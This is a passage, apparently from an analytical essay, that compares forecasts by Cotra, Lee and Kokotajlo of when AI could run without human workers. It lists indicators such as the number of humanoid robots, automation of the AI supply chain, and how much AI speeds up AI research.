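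- **Number and cost of humanoids:** Lee would expect self-sufficient AI sooner if the number of humanoids rose quickly, or if they became cheaper and easier to repair than expected. Shipments have been growing about as fast as in the quickest row of the robot table, though few of the machines do factory work.
- **Work in the AI supply chain:** Cotra expects robots of any kind to take over more of its tasks within the next few years if her forecast is right.
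- **Speed of AI research:** The AI Futures Project tracks how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies and the pace of AI progress as a whole.

The last sign is mostly evidence about the cognitive interval. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made software engineers at these companies twice as fast, and that the gain above their unaided speed was doubling every five months. He thought fully automated coding would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. To reach that, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If the speedup reached 20-fold sooner, superhuman AI would probably arrive earlier, but power stations would still need human repair crews.

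Cotra and Lee would interpret some evidence differently. If robotics advanced rapidly but companies made few humanoids, Lee would take it as a sign that people still had an essential role, such as repairing fixed robots and carrying parts to them. If humanoids replaced a growing share of workers directly, Lee could imagine that share reaching 100% after a decade or so. Cotra agrees that humanoids might be necessary for the last tasks but would also count progress by specialised machines. A chip factory with many more specialised robots, no humanoids and half its former repair staff would support her forecast, while Lee would ask why it still needed the other half.
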